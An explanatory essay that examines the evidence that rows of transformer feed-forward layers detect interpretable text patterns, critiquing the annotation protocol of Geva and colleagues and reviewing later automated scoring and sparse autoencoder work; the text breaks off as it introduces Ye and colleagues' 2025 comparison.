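# Evidence that first-layer rows of transformer feed-forward layers detect interpretable input patterns

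## What the rows of a feed-forward layer's first matrix are

Current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Given some text, a transformer computes a probability for every word that might come next. It does this in a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part, which many papers call an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The feed-forward parts hold about two thirds of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and in 2020 their role was still largely unexplored.

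Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that each row of a feed-forward layer's first weight matrix responds to a recognisable pattern in the text, such as text that ends with the word "substitutes" or a passage about television shows. In their account, a partner row in the second matrix then favours the words likely to come next. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what "responds to a pattern" means, which in turn depends on what a row of the first matrix does.

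### From text to vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A prefix is the beginning of a sentence up to and including some token. If every word counts as one token, "The ship left port" has four prefixes: "The", "The ship", "The ship left" and the whole sentence. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers (d was 1,024 in the model that Geva and colleagues studied), and every layer then adds to these hidden vectors. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the vector after a layer as the vector before it, plus the output of attention, plus the output of the feed-forward part. This running sum is usually called the residual stream.

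Attention's output at a token is a weighted mix of information from that token and, in a model that predicts from left to right, the tokens before it. The feed-forward layer applies the same function to each position independently (Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues, 2019, *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*). But attention comes first within each layer, so when the feed-forward layer receives the vector at "port", that vector already carries information from "The ship left". A function of a single vector can therefore depend on the whole prefix, and we can speak of "the vector of a prefix", meaning the vector at its last token. This vector has gone through one attention step in the first layer and sixteen by the sixteenth.

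The model normalises the vector before the feed-forward layer receives it. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) shows that, apart from a learned rescaling and shift, this puts every vector at the same distance from the origin. The vectors for different prefixes then differ only in direction.

### Keys, values and memory coefficients

Geva and colleagues write the feed-forward layer, leaving out constant offsets (bias terms), as

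FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the vector of a prefix, K and V are weight matrices with N rows and d columns each, and f is a non-linear function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. The product x · Kᵀ is a list of N numbers, one for each row of K. Each is the inner product of x with that row: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. Write kᵢ for the i-th row of K, vᵢ for the i-th row of V, and mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ). The same formula then becomes a weighted sum:

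FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m_N v_N

The row kᵢ is a *key*, the row vᵢ is its *value*, and mᵢ is the key's *memory coefficient* on this input. Attention heads have different "keys", but here a key is always a row of a feed-forward layer's first matrix. In papers, a feed-forward "neuron" usually means the key, coefficient and value together.

A small case with d = 3 and N = 2 shows the steps. Let the prefix vector be x = (2, −1, −1), and let the layer have these rows:

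| | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | k₁ = (1, 0, −1) | v₁ = (0, 1, 2) |
| 2 | k₂ = (−1, 1, 1) | v₂ = (5, 0, 0) |

The inner product of x with k₁ is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, and ReLU leaves it at 3. The inner product with k₂ is −2 − 1 − 1 = −4, which ReLU sets to zero. The output is 3 · (0, 1, 2) + 0 · (5, 0, 0) = (0, 3, 6), which the model adds to the residual stream. The second key is inactive, so its value contributes nothing. A bias term would only shift the threshold at which a key becomes active.

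The model in the 2020 study has 16 layers with 4,096 keys each, or 65,536 in all. Each layer's K and V together contain 2 × 4,096 × 1,024 weights, about 8.4 million, which is twice as many as the layer's attention part contains.

### Why single rows, and why one row may have several meanings

The individual rows matter because the function f acts on each of the N coordinates separately. If f were the identity, replacing k₁ with k₁ + k₂ and v₂ with v₂ − v₁ in the toy layer would leave the output unchanged for every x. Infinitely many sets of rows would then describe the same layer, and it would be pointless to ask what any one of them detects. With ReLU, the same replacement changes the output. The new first key is (0, 1, 0) and its inner product with the example input x is −1, so both coefficients are now zero and the output is (0, 0, 0) instead of (0, 3, 6).

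Interpretability researchers call such a set of coordinates a *privileged basis*. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of internal coordinates that accounts for how Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. Sets drawn from the coefficients in the middle of the feed-forward layers were about a hundred times smaller than sets drawn from the layers' output coordinates. They suggest this is probably because the coefficients form a privileged basis.

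With ReLU, doubling a key and halving its value leaves the output unchanged, so the size of a memory coefficient means little for comparing keys. Ranking prefixes for a single key is still safe. To compare across keys, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tried multiplying each coefficient by the length of its value vector.

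A row need not have a single meaning, because its inner product with x depends only on how far x extends in one direction, and many different vectors extend equally far in it. In the toy layer, a second prefix with the vector (1, 1, −2) again has an inner product of 3 with k₁ and a negative one with k₂. The layer therefore adds the same vector as before, although the two prefixes may have nothing in common that a person would recognise.

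The *superposition* hypothesis also gives a reason to expect training to produce such overlaps. It holds that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own nearly orthogonal direction, spread over several neurons (summarised in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, 2024). A single neuron then takes part in several features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes layers that contain both cleanly interpretable and mixed neurons, and calls neurons in the first feed-forward layer of transformer language models often extremely mixed. A key that responds to several unrelated patterns is called *polysemantic*.

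### Where the key-value reading came from

The vocabulary of keys and values comes from work on networks with an explicit memory. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) describes a question-answering model that stores statements as vectors. The model takes the inner product of the question's vector with each stored vector, turns the results into weights with a softmax (a function that makes the weights positive and sum to one), and returns the weighted sum of a second set of vectors. Replacing the softmax with ReLU gives the feed-forward formula. In the toy example, a softmax would give the two keys weights of about 0.999 and 0.001, while ReLU gives them 3 and 0, and raising one coefficient does not lower the other. The 2015 network also filled its memory with new statements for each question, while a transformer's keys and values are fixed once training ends.

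The 2019 paper on persistent memory made the comparison in the opposite direction. It replaced ReLU with a softmax, dropped the biases, and noted that the rows of the first matrix then act as keys and the columns of the second as values (columns because the paper writes the second matrix transposed). It then introduced transformers without feed-forward layers, in which attention also covers a fixed set of learned key and value vectors. These performed about as well as standard transformers. Geva and colleagues accept the analogy but point out that the experiment shows little about what an ordinary feed-forward layer stores.

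Geva and colleagues used an older method, looking at the inputs that activate a unit most. Rethmeier, Saxena and Augenstein (2019) trace it in *TX-Ray* to a 2009 paper on image networks by Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who held that the pattern a unit responds to most is a good first approximation to what the unit does. Erhan's group also noted that it is unclear how to combine many strongly activating images. Text is easier because one can count recurring tokens, and *TX-Ray* builds on such counts. Geva and colleagues instead gave people the 25 prefixes with the highest memory coefficients for a key and asked what the prefixes had in common.

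### Gated layers

Most of the later work concerns models with a different feed-forward layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested *gated* layers, which have three weight matrices instead of two. The common variant, SwiGLU, is

FF(x) = (Swish(x · Gᵀ) ⊙ (x · Uᵀ)) · V

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry and Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. Such layers have largely displaced the older kind, according to *Prox* (2026), which lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models with SwiGLU.

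In a gated layer, two rows share the role of the key. To compute each value's coefficient, the layer takes the input's inner product with a row of G, applies the non-linearity, and multiplies the result by the input's inner product with a row of U. The coefficient can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the layer can add a value on one kind of prefix and subtract the same value on another.

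Ye and colleagues call G the key matrix and U the gate, while Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, call the rows of G the gate and the rows of U the linear input. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, argue that when the coefficient is large, a gated neuron selects approximately for one direction, which is the sum of the two rows if the coefficient is positive and the U row minus the G row if it is negative. They therefore count each gated neuron as two features.

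### Three claims about a key

Geva and colleagues write that keys correlate with patterns, and also that feed-forward layers "act as pattern detectors". The second wording is much stronger. It helps to separate the possible claims because each needs a different kind of evidence.

The weakest claim, the shared-pattern claim, is that a key's top prefixes share a pattern. Readers can check it by reading the prefixes, if they also know how often people would find a pattern in a meaningless list.

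The selectivity claim is that the key activates on that pattern and on little else. The top prefixes are poor evidence for this because they are such a small part of what activates a key. Geva and colleagues found that a typical prefix activates between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer, so an average key is active on roughly 10% to 50% of all prefixes. Their training text, a collection of Wikipedia articles, has over 100 million tokens and about as many prefixes. If the same shares hold there, an average key is active on ten million prefixes or more, and the top 25 are at most one in 400,000 of them. A list of top prefixes also cannot show whether the pattern occurs in thousands of places where the key is inactive.

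A defender of the detector view can reply that only strong activations should count, and evidence from newer models gives this reply some support. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the units of transcoders, which are wider networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer with few units active at a time. They used an automated test of how well a unit's activating texts can be told apart from other texts. On the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder units. When the examples came from the whole range of activation, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the transcoder units' scores. For a typical neuron, then, the shared-pattern claim may hold while the selectivity claim fails, unless the selectivity claim is limited to the strongest activations.

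The use claim, that the model uses the key for that pattern, is the strongest. Even perfect selectivity would not establish it. If v₁ in the toy layer were (0, 0, 0), the first key could track its pattern without error and still have no effect on the model's predictions. Testing the claim requires changing the coefficient, running the rest of the model, and seeing how the output changes. Arora and colleagues did this for groups of neurons. They held everything outside a chosen group at its average activation and found that about 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form. This is good evidence that the coefficients affect the output, but it concerns a group of neurons and one task. It does not show that any single key in the group affects the output through the pattern an annotator would name for it.

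## How the original study collected and labelled trigger prefixes

To test the shared-pattern claim, Geva and colleagues used a program to find the top 25 prefixes, or trigger examples, for each sampled key, and had people read and label them.

### The model and its corpus

The model is a 16-layer language model by Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli. It has 247 million weights, about 134 million of them in the K and V matrices. Its vocabulary contains about 270,000 tokens, most of them whole words, so a label such as "ends with 'substitutes'" usually refers to a single token. The corpus is WikiText-103, the Wikipedia collection Baevski and Auli used to train the model.

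Geva and colleagues searched the training text because they assumed that the patterns keys store come from training examples. To measure the share of keys that are active on a typical prefix, they used text outside the training set, because they wanted to see how the model behaves in use and not which examples it "memorizes". Since the labels come from the training text, they describe what keys respond to in text the model had already seen. A key could in principle have a list with a clear pattern because the model memorised a handful of similar sentences. The study did not label a second set of lists from held-out text, which would have shown how often this happens.

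### From a hundred million prefixes to 25

The search has four steps.

1. spaCy, a software library for processing text, splits the corpus into sentences.
2. The model processes each sentence, and the program computes a memory coefficient for every prefix.
3. Geva and colleagues pick 10 keys at random from each of the 16 layers, 160 in all.
4. For each of these keys, the program keeps the 25 prefixes that have the largest inner product with the key.

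A single pass over a sentence gives the vectors of all its prefixes, because attention in this model uses only the current and earlier tokens. The vector at the third token, for example, is the same whether or not a fourth token follows. This saves computation, but scoring all 65,536 keys on every prefix in the corpus still gives more than six trillion coefficients.

We can work through the ranking with the first toy key from before, k₁ = (1, 0, −1), and a corpus of two sentences, "The ship left port" and "Rain fell". The vectors below are invented.

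| Prefix | Vector | Inner product with k₁ | Memory coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | (−1, 2, 1) | −2 | 0 |
| The ship | (1, 2, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| The ship left | (2, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| The ship left port | (1, 2, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| Rain | (2, 1, −1) | 3 | 3 |
| Rain fell | (−1, −1, 2) | −3 | 0 |

The top two trigger examples are "Rain" and "The ship left port". They come from different sentences and differ in length, and an annotator would have to work out what connects them.

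The method always returns as many prefixes as requested, even if the key is inactive on some of them. In the toy corpus, a list of the top four would include "The ship", on which the key is inactive. This hardly matters for most keys in a corpus of 100 million prefixes, but a weaker form of the problem remains. In slides for a June 2025 seminar on the study at LMU Munich, Kaiwei Lei pointed out that some neurons reach activations of 200 while others stay between −1 and 1. Both kinds get 25 trigger examples, and the annotators' labels count equally for both.

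Geva and colleagues also do not describe removing near-duplicates. A list of trigger prefixes can include two prefixes of the same sentence, or two copies of a sentence that occurs twice in Wikipedia. The one list they print in full contains "She decides not to press" twice, once with a capital letter and once without. Since a pattern needs only three prefixes to count, a few repeated sentences could produce a pattern.

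### What the sentence cutting removes

Geva and colleagues split the corpus into sentences to simplify the annotation and some later analyses. Since each prefix starts at the beginning of its sentence, the annotator reads everything that the model received. If the model had received whole articles, a key might have responded to something in an earlier paragraph that the annotator would not see.

Processing each sentence separately also changes what the keys can respond to. One of the printed trigger examples is "It requires players to press". The preceding sentences in the article presumably explain what "It" is, but the model processed this sentence without them, so its vector at "press" carries no information about the article's subject beyond what these five words supply. If a key responds to the subject of a passage over many sentences, its top prefixes would come from sentences that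 happen to name their subject. The 25 prefixes might then suggest that the key detects a particular name or phrase, when in running text it responds to something broader.

It is hard to say how large this effect is. It probably matters more for keys that respond to topics than for keys that respond to a last word, since the last word is always there. If anything, that would make the study's count of semantic patterns too low.

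### The labelling rules

The annotators were graduate students in natural language processing. Each received the 25 prefixes of a key and had to do the following:

- find repeated patterns that occur in at least 3 of the 25 prefixes;
- describe each pattern in words;
- class each pattern as shallow (for example a recurring n-gram, which is a sequence of n tokens) or semantic (a recurring topic);
- mark each of the 25 prefixes with the pattern or patterns it contains.

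The last instruction enforces the first because annotators have to point to the prefixes that contain each pattern they claim. A prefix can have several marks, including marks of both kinds, and counts towards coverage if it has at least one.

One expert labelled each key. Geva and colleagues do not say how many experts took part or whether the experts knew which layer a key came from. Knowing the layer could have affected the finding that patterns change from lower to upper layers, since an annotator who expects topics in upper layers may be quicker to see them there.

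Five keys serve as examples in the study. The table gives one trigger example for each.

| Layer | Key | Pattern | Class | A trigger example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 449 | Ends with "substitutes" | shallow | In German service, they were used as substitutes |
| 6 | 2546 | Military, ends with "base" or "bases" | shallow and semantic | Aircraft from all four carriers attacked the Australian base |
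| 10 | 2997 | A "part of" relation | semantic | He was also a part of the Indian delegation |
| 13 | 2989 | Ends with a time range | semantic | Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until |
| 16 | 1935 | TV shows | semantic | From the original NBC daytime version, archived |

Some labels claim much more than others. A computer could check "ends with 'substitutes'". Another of the three prefixes printed for this key describes a man who "came off the substitutes", presumably a bench at a football match, so the key responds to the written word in at least two meanings. The time-range label is classed as semantic but is nearly as easy to check, because all three printed examples contain clock times and break off at or near the end of a range.

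"A 'part of' relation" is much looser. The three examples for key 2997 concern a member of a team, a member of a delegation, and a film's place in a top-ten list. A reader can see the connection once it has a name, but it is less clear that a second reader would choose the same name. It is also unclear how many other Wikipedia sentences would fit it, and there could be many, because encyclopaedia articles often place people and things in groups.

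### The results

The experts found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys, and an average of 3.6 per key. Depending on the layer, 65% to 80% of the trigger prefixes fit at least one pattern, or about 16 to 20 in a list of 25.

If we accept the labels, keys without a recognisable pattern, as this protocol defines one, are probably rare in the model as a whole, even though the 160 sampled keys are only about a quarter of one percent of the total. If 2% of all keys had no pattern, a random sample of 160 would miss all of them only about 4% of the time. The evidence for any single layer is much weaker because the sample includes only ten keys from each layer. If a quarter of a layer's keys had no pattern, ten random keys would still all have one about 6% of the time.

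The same goes for differences in coverage between layers. Each layer's figure is an average over ten keys, so if one key's coverage fell from 88% to 20%, the figure would drop by almost 7 percentage points, nearly half the gap between the best and worst layers.

The average of 3.6 patterns per key deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a pattern needs only three prefixes, or 12% of a list, to count. A key whose 25 prefixes fall into eight unrelated groups of three, with one left over, has the same 96% coverage as a key with a single pattern in 24 of its prefixes. Coverage alone therefore doesn't distinguish a key that looks like a detector from one that is about as polysemantic as a list of 25 allows.

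If the patterns of a typical key did not overlap, each would cover about five of the key's 25 prefixes. Overlap makes the real figure larger, but Geva and colleagues report neither the overlap nor the pattern sizes. The share of prefixes that fit a key's largest pattern would have been more useful, because it would be high for a key with one meaning and low for a key with eight.

A key with several patterns need not have several meanings, though. The 3.6 patterns found per key on average may include two descriptions of the same thing, or a word and the topic in which it usually occurs. Geva and colleagues print only one list in full, for key 895 of layer 5, and it has examples of this and several other difficulties.

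### Key 895 of layer 5

The annotator found two patterns in this list, classing "Ends with the word 'press'" as shallow and "Press/news related" as semantic. The 25 prefixes divide as follows.

| Marks | Prefixes | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Only "ends with 'press'" | 18 | The player is able to press |
| Both patterns | 3 | Groening told the press |
| Only "press/news related" | 1 | Hard to go back to the game after that news |
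| Neither | 3 | Leto switched |

Of the 25 prefixes, 21 have the first pattern and 4 have the second, semantic pattern. Three of those 4 also end with "press", so the two patterns together cover 22 prefixes, or 88%, which is higher than the average for any layer.

"Press" is a verb in ten of the listed prefixes, as in "She decides not to press", and a noun in eleven. One of the nouns is "a Gorilla press", a wrestling move, and the other ten seem to concern journalists or press events. So at this depth the key responds to the written word across at least three meanings, which supports the annotator's decision to call the main pattern shallow.

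The marks for the second pattern are harder to accept. The annotator marked "Groening told the press" as "press/news related" but not "In post-trailer interviews, Bungie staff members told gaming press", which uses "told" and "press" in the same sense. The annotator also left "At post-game press" and "At the post-match press" unmarked, though both probably continue with "conference". Of the ten prefixes in which "press" seems to mean the news media or an event for them, the annotator marked three.

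If a second annotator had marked all ten, the semantic pattern would have 11 prefixes instead of 4. Coverage would stay at 88%, because all ten end with "press" and already count. But the number of prefixes with both a shallow and a semantic pattern would rise from 3 to 10, and the number with only a shallow pattern would fall from 18 to 11. For this key at least, a disagreement between annotators would leave coverage unchanged but alter the division into shallow and semantic patterns, which the study's comparison of layers depends on.

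"Games and players" could be a third pattern. Eleven of the 25 prefixes contain "player", "players" or some form of "game", in contexts such as players pressing buttons, a game appearing on the Nintendo DS and the press covering a match. One of the eleven, "Space Gun was well received by the video game", has no mark. Recording this pattern would have raised coverage to 92%. The annotator may have noticed it and thought it was an accident of the corpus. The published rules require only that a pattern occur three times, and don't explain how to treat such accidents.

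The remaining unmarked prefixes are "Leto switched" and a sentence about a quarterback that also breaks off at "switched". If one more prefix had ended with "switched", that ending would have qualified as a pattern.

The word "press" must occur far more than 25 times in 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, yet four of the key's top 25 prefixes end with other words. The key therefore responded more strongly to those four than to nearly every occurrence of "press" in the corpus, which would not happen if it simply detected the word. Either something besides the word raises the coefficient, perhaps the games, or the key also responds to a few things unrelated to "press". We would need the prefixes below the top 25 to find out, and the annotators did not get those.

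### One reader per key

Studies that rely on human labels normally have at least two people label some of the same items and report how often they agree. Geva and colleagues had only one expert label each key, so they could not measure agreement.

Percent agreement would not have been enough either, because annotators can agree by chance. If two annotators each mark 75% of prefixes as covered at random, they will both mark about 56% of prefixes and both leave about 6% unmarked, so they will agree on about 62.5%. Researchers therefore usually report a corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement and divides the result by its largest possible value. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two annotators with the same marking rates agreed on 80% of prefixes, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625),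 or about 0.47, which is conventionally considered only moderate agreement.

Even that would test the easier half of the task, because the annotators also had to come up with the patterns, and two people may describe the same list in different words or find different things in it. A stricter test would give a second person only the description, such as "a 'part of' relation", and ask them to pick out the trigger examples from a mixture that includes other prefixes. A vague description would fail this test even if everyone who read the original list agreed with it.

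Lei's slides raise the more basic worry that people tend to see patterns in noise (*apophenia*). The instructions make this more likely, because asking annotators to identify repeated patterns suggests that there are some, and the annotators got no lists known to be meaningless for comparison. If experts find something in all 160 lists, the design doesn't show whether every key has a pattern or whether these experts, given these instructions, would find something in any list.

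### How much repetition would chance produce?

In the published version of the study, from November 2021, Geva and colleagues write that a pattern in three prefixes strongly indicates a connection to the key, because randomly drawn sentences would be unlikely to show such repetition. The first version, from December 2020, contains the same rule of three and the same results, but not this remark. They added no measurement to support the claim and had no annotator read random prefixes.

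The claim is mostly right for last words, because three of 25 random prefixes are unlikely to end with the same word unless that word is very common. If a word makes up one in 10,000 tokens, the probability that three or more of 25 random prefixes end with it is about two in a billion. So 21 prefixes ending with "press" are good evidence of a link to key 895, even without a control experiment. But if a word makes up 5% of all tokens, as "the" roughly does in English, three or more of 25 random prefixes end with it about 13% of the time. A pattern like "ends with 'the'" would therefore mean little if it covered only three prefixes.

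The threshold of three prefixes is weakest for topics. Suppose Wikipedia consisted of ten equally common topics, such as sport, music and warfare, and an annotator accepted each of them as a pattern. A given topic would then have a 46% chance of appearing at least three times among 25 random prefixes, so on average 4.6 of the ten topics would pass the threshold. Each prefix would have a 71% chance of sharing its topic with at least two of the other 24, and so of counting as covered. The next table gives the results for finer divisions of topics.

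| Equally common topics in the corpus | Patterns expected in 25 random prefixes | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 71% |
| 20 | 2.5 | 34% |
| 50 | 0.7 | 8% |
| *Reported for real keys* | *3.6* | *65–80%* |

If the corpus is divided into ten topics, chance alone gives averages close to those in the study, but with fifty topics it gives averages near zero. How strongly the averages support the finding therefore depends on how broad a topic the annotators accepted, and the phrase "recurring topic" leaves that to their judgment. Some of the printed labels are fairly broad. For example, "TV shows" might well be one of about twenty topics that cover most of this corpus.

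The calculation does not account for the experts probably being pickier than the annotator we imagined, and a semantic pattern in 20 of 25 prefixes would be hard to get by chance even with ten topics. But it also leaves out that a real prefix has a last word, a grammatical form and perhaps a relation such as "part of" as well as a topic, and each of these is another chance for three prefixes to coincide. I would not conclude from the table that the patterns are accidental, only that the averages alone cannot rule this out for topics. Individual lists like the one for key 895 can rule it out for words.

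Mixing random prefixes in among the real ones, without the annotators' knowledge, would have measured how readily they find patterns, but it would not have shown that the keys are special. The 25 prefixes whose vectors extend furthest in any direction, even a random one, are alike in that respect. The residual stream starts out as the vector of the token itself, so in the lower layers prefixes with the same last word probably have similar vectors, and the top prefixes for a random direction in layer 1 might share a last word too. In that case a shared pattern would reflect how the model arranges its inputs, whether or not training had shaped the key to pick it out. Separating these explanations requires running the same search with random directions or an untrained network, as others did in later work.

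### What others can rerun

Unlike the 2020 version, the published version links to the code for the experiments and has an appendix on the implementation. The appendix identifies the exact model, which can be downloaded from *Neural Language Modeling*, a documentation page for fairseq, the toolkit that Baevski and Auli's model comes with. WikiText-103 and spaCy are also public, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the search and obtain top prefixes for all 65,536 keys. The results may differ slightly because Geva and colleagues do not name the version of spaCy, and another version may place some sentence boundaries differently.

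The paper prints all 25 prefixes and their labels for key 895, and three prefixes for each of the five keys in its table of examples. It does not list the 160 sampled keys or the patterns that the experts found in them. A new group could label a fresh sample under the same rules, with two readers per key and some random lists mixed in, and compare its averages with the original 3.6 patterns per key and 65–80% coverage. This would be a fairly small job, since the original annotation covered 4,000 prefixes. Geva and colleagues suggested automating the search for patterns, and Ye and colleagues later re-examined the keys with modern interpretability benchmarks.

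## Whether the patterns hold up against controls and automatic scoring

The original study used only one reader per key and did not include lists of unrelated prefixes for comparison. Later researchers supplied a version of both checks by having language models read the prefixes. A program can apply the same rule to every key in a model and then to an untrained network.

### Explaining a key, then predicting its activations

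In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 keys of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers of 6,400 keys each. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues describe the four-step procedure in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023).

1. GPT-2 XL processes 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long, and a program records every key's activation at every token.
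2. For each key, GPT-4 receives the five excerpts with the highest activations, with a number next to each token, and writes a short explanation such as "days of the week".
3. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and predicts how active the key will be at each token of some further excerpts.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

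The first two steps follow the original protocol, with GPT-4 in place of the graduate student. The last two steps add a test of whether the explanation works on texts that GPT-4 did not use to write it.

Most explanations scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the activation data, reports an average score of 0.15, with scores falling with depth. In a summary with the same title as the study, OpenAI counted over 1,000 keys with a score of at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) put the number at about 1,700 in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Both counts are well under 1% of the keys GPT-4 tried to explain, and OpenAI added that most of these high-scoring keys were not very interesting.

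A low correlation doesn't mean that a key has no pattern. Suppose a key is equally active on four unrelated kinds of token, all equally rare, and inactive everywhere else, and that the explanation names one kind exactly and leaves out the other three. If the four kinds together make up a share p of all tokens and the named kind a share q, the correlation is

√( q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) )

For rare tokens this is close to √(q/p), which here is √(1/4), or 0.5. The correlation would fall to 0.15 if the key had about 44 such patterns, so a few patterns per key can't alone explain the average in GPT-2 XL. Weak activations on many other kinds of text and GPT-4's mistakes probably lower the correlation further.

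OpenAI found that people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4, and that scores rose with the ability of the explaining model. The wording of the request mattered less. Lee and colleagues tried four new prompts on random samples of keys, 480 with GPT-4 as the explainer and 960 with the weaker GPT-3.5. With GPT-4, the original prompt and all four new ones gave an average of about 0.12. With GPT-3.5, the best new prompt raised the average from 0.10 to 0.12. (GPT-3.5 made the predictions in both cases.)

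In the same study, five authors rated GPT-4's explanations from 1 to 5 while looking at each key's activations in OpenAI's online viewer. The keys were drawn from those that had originally scored above 0.35. Explanations from the original prompt received an average rating of 4.4, but explanations of keys from this group had an average correlation of only 0.23 when Lee and colleagues scored them again. (That average is below the 0.35 cutoff probably because the predicting model was weaker and some keys had scored high by chance the first time.) This bears directly on the original annotation, because people who can see a key's activations can evidently be satisfied with an explanation that predicts them poorly.

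Explanations with high scores can also be inaccurate. Huang and colleagues took 300 of the keys with scores of at least 0.8 and generated sentences that contained an instance of the explained concept. On average, the key was active on 64% of them. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the key was active, and the explanation fitted only 50% of that text. One key with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A measure combining both percentages was 0.56 for the real pairs of keys and explanations and 0.00 for random pairs, so the explanations did contain a good deal of information.

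The correlation score misses such errors because it is computed on five excerpts where the key is highly active and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a key that is active only on "2000" but is explained as "2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001", which is very unlikely.

### Polysemantic keys and superposition

OpenAI gave two reasons why a short explanation might fail for a key. The key could respond to many distinct concepts, or to a single concept that people have no word for. The superposition hypothesis gives a reason to expect the first case, called polysemanticity. For example, four keys could represent six features if each feature activated a different pair of keys.

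| Feature of the text | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock times | active | active | | |
| Ships | active | | active | |
| TV shows | active | | | active |
| A "part of" relation | | active | active | |
| Chemistry | | active | | active |
| Cricket | | | active | active |

Every feature has its own pair of keys, so the rest of the network can use the pair to identify which feature is present. But no single key represents just one feature. The top prefixes of key 1 would mix clock times, ships and TV shows, so an annotator might reasonably list three patterns or give up.

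The code becomes ambiguous when features occur together. A prefix about ships and chemistry activates all four keys, and so does one about cricket and clock times. Superposition therefore makes sense only for features that rarely occur together, which is true of most specific topics. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of keys. With 4,096 keys there are about 8.4 million pairs, and each key belongs to 4,095 of them. Real networks need not use pairs or activations of equal size, but the example shows that a layer can be quite orderly as a whole even when each key seems to respond to unrelated inputs.

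If this is what happens, combinations of keys should be easier to explain than single keys. Bills and colleagues tested this in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL by starting from random combinations of keys and adjusting them to raise the explanation score. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on the study, the resulting combinations scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's single keys. The comparison favours the combinations, since the procedure selected only them for a high score. It still shows that the activations contain directions that GPT-4 could explain and that few single keys follow.

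Another test is to look for known features in the activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers to detect a given feature of the text from only a few keys at a time. They concluded that early layers represent many features in superposition, through sparse combinations of keys, while middle layers have keys that seem dedicated to a single feature. This suggests that the share of keys that detect a single feature depends on the layer.

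Much of the field responded to superposition by training *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network with one wide hidden layer that takes a model's internal vector, computes thousands of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned vectors. Researchers treat each coefficient as a learned feature and can look at the texts where it is largest, as they would for a key. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that human raters found such features clearly more interpretable than the neurons of a small, one-layer transformer. For a while, this made single keys look like the wrong thing to study.

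### Yes-or-no scoring

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) point out that the features learned by one public set of autoencoders for two of Google's Gemma models would need tens of millions of explanations. Predicting an activation for every token of every test excerpt is too expensive at that scale, so researchers now mostly use an easier test, which is to predict from the explanation whether the feature is active in a given text.

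In one of several versions of automatic scoring, which Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists as the "fuzz" score, a model judges whether the highlighted tokens in a text fit the explanation. The activating texts come from the feature's whole range of activation, and texts in which the feature is inactive have random tokens highlighted for comparison. EleutherAI, the research group behind this score, warns that random texts are a weak test of whether an explanation is too broad, for much the same reason as in the "2001" example.

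SAEBench, a suite of tests that Adam Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, contains a yes-or-no test of this kind. As Ye and colleagues describe it, GPT-4o writes an explanation of a feature from texts that activate it, then labels 14 new texts, two of which activate the feature. The score is the share of correct labels.

If GPT-4o labelled all 14 texts inactive, it would get 12 right and score 0.86 without using the explanation. If it labelled two random texts active, it would score 0.76 on average. A score of 0.71 means about four wrong labels out of 14. At most two of these can be missed activations, so at least two must be false alarms. Either many explanations are too broad, or more texts activate the feature than the description suggests, which could easily happen with keys that are active on a large share of all text. The scores are useful for comparing one kind of feature with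 another, but 0.71 does not mean that 71% of the keys are interpretable.

### Original keys, learned features and an untrained network

Ye and colleagues published the most direct test of the original keys in October 2025. They treated each key's coefficient as a feature and used SAEBench to compare these features with sparse autoencoder and transcoder features for the same layer. They tested five models and reported the main results for the middle layers of two, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They also scored a randomly initialised network, whose weights had not been trained.

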